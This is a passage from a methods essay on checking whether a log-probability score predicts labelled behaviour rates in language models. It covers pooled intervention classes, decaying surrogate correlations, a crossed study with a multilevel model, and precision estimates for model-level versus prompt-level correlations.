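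The relationship may therefore depend on the type of intervention. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of intervention. Neither class shows a relationship on its own, but pooling them gives an $R^2$ of 0.81 because one class has larger average effects on both measures. The same could happen if a study combined minor edits to system prompts with heavy fine-tuning. Schultzberg advises defining the classes in advance and never pooling them. *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* describes an intermediate option from medical statistics, a single model that lets the relationship vary between classes of treatment.

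A strong correlation in past studies may also not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 in an early analysis of ten trials, but 0.46 in a later one of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective later treatments may have weakened the link. New training methods could similarly weaken the link between a log-probability score and the labels.

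Developers who stop labelling generations once they trust the score may not notice if it stops predicting the labels. Schultzberg simulated a team that released changes without A/B tests whenever the eval gain was large enough. Partway through the simulation, large gains stopped benefiting users. The team's remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in 1.7% of runs. Testing a random 40% of the changes that would otherwise have skipped an A/B test revealed it in 96%.

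### One study for several questions

A crossed study, in which every model answers every prompt, can address several of the questions at once. With 150 prompts, ten models and ten generations per model for each prompt, it needs 15,000 judge labels. The researcher also scores the same targets in every model. People then label about 1,000 of the generations, 100 per model, with flagged and unflagged ones sampled separately.

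Let $p_{im}$ be the behaviour rate for prompt $i$ and model $m$, and $s_{im}$ the score. A multilevel model, a regression that allows for grouped data, can estimate separate slopes within and between models:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \alpha + \beta_W\,(s_{im} - \bar s_m) + \beta_B\,(\bar s_m - \bar s) + u_m + v_i + e_{im}.$$

The within-model slope $\beta_W$ is the change in the log-odds of the behaviour per unit of score across one model's prompts. The between-model slope $\beta_B$ is the change per unit of the models' average scores. The terms $u_m$, $v_i$ and $e_{im}$ allow for differences between models, prompts and model-prompt pairs that the score does not explain. Another term can let $\beta_W$ vary by model. The human labels provide the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and these link $p_{im}$ to the judged rate through the formula given earlier.

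The study estimates correlations across prompts much more precisely than correlations across models. An observed correlation of 0.65 across one model's 150 prompts has a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.73, while the same correlation across ten independent models has an interval from 0.03 to 0.91. Using 30 models and 50 prompts would require the same number of judge labels. It would narrow the interval across models to 0.38 to 0.82 and widen the interval across each model's prompts to 0.45 to 0.79.

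More generations from the same ten models would help little. If the rates average 10% and vary between prompts as in the earlier Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, sampling noise adds only 0.7 percentage points of error to each model's average. Correcting for the judge's errors with 100 human labels per model adds about 1.4 points, assuming sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97.

Ten models may be too few to fit a multilevel model reliably. In simulations with ten trials, Buyse and colleagues found that the fitting procedure for a related model succeeded 82% of the time when trials differed substantially and 44% when they differed little. With 50 trials, the figures were 100% and 98%. A simpler alternative is to fit a separate regression for each model, then compare the models' average scores and rates.

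The researcher can use the same data to test calibration by leaving out one model at a time and comparing the rates predicted for it with the observed ones. Holding back prompts tests whether the predictions extend to new prompts of the same kind.

The crossed study cannot show whether a training run has changed the behaviour or whether lowering the score would reduce the behaviour, because its ten models differ in many ways at once and none is a modified version of another. The first question requires checkpoints from several training runs, and the second requires many interventions on the same starting model.

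An intervention study could also use 15,000 labels, with two generations for each of 150 prompts from each of 50 modified versions of one model. The original model's generations would need additional labels, but any error in its rate would shift all 50 changes equally without affecting the correlation. Sampling noise would add about 1.6 percentage points of error to each modified version's rate. If the true changes in rate had a standard deviation of three points, the measured changes would have a reliability of 0.78, and a true correlation of 0.8 between the changes in score and in rate would appear as about 0.71.
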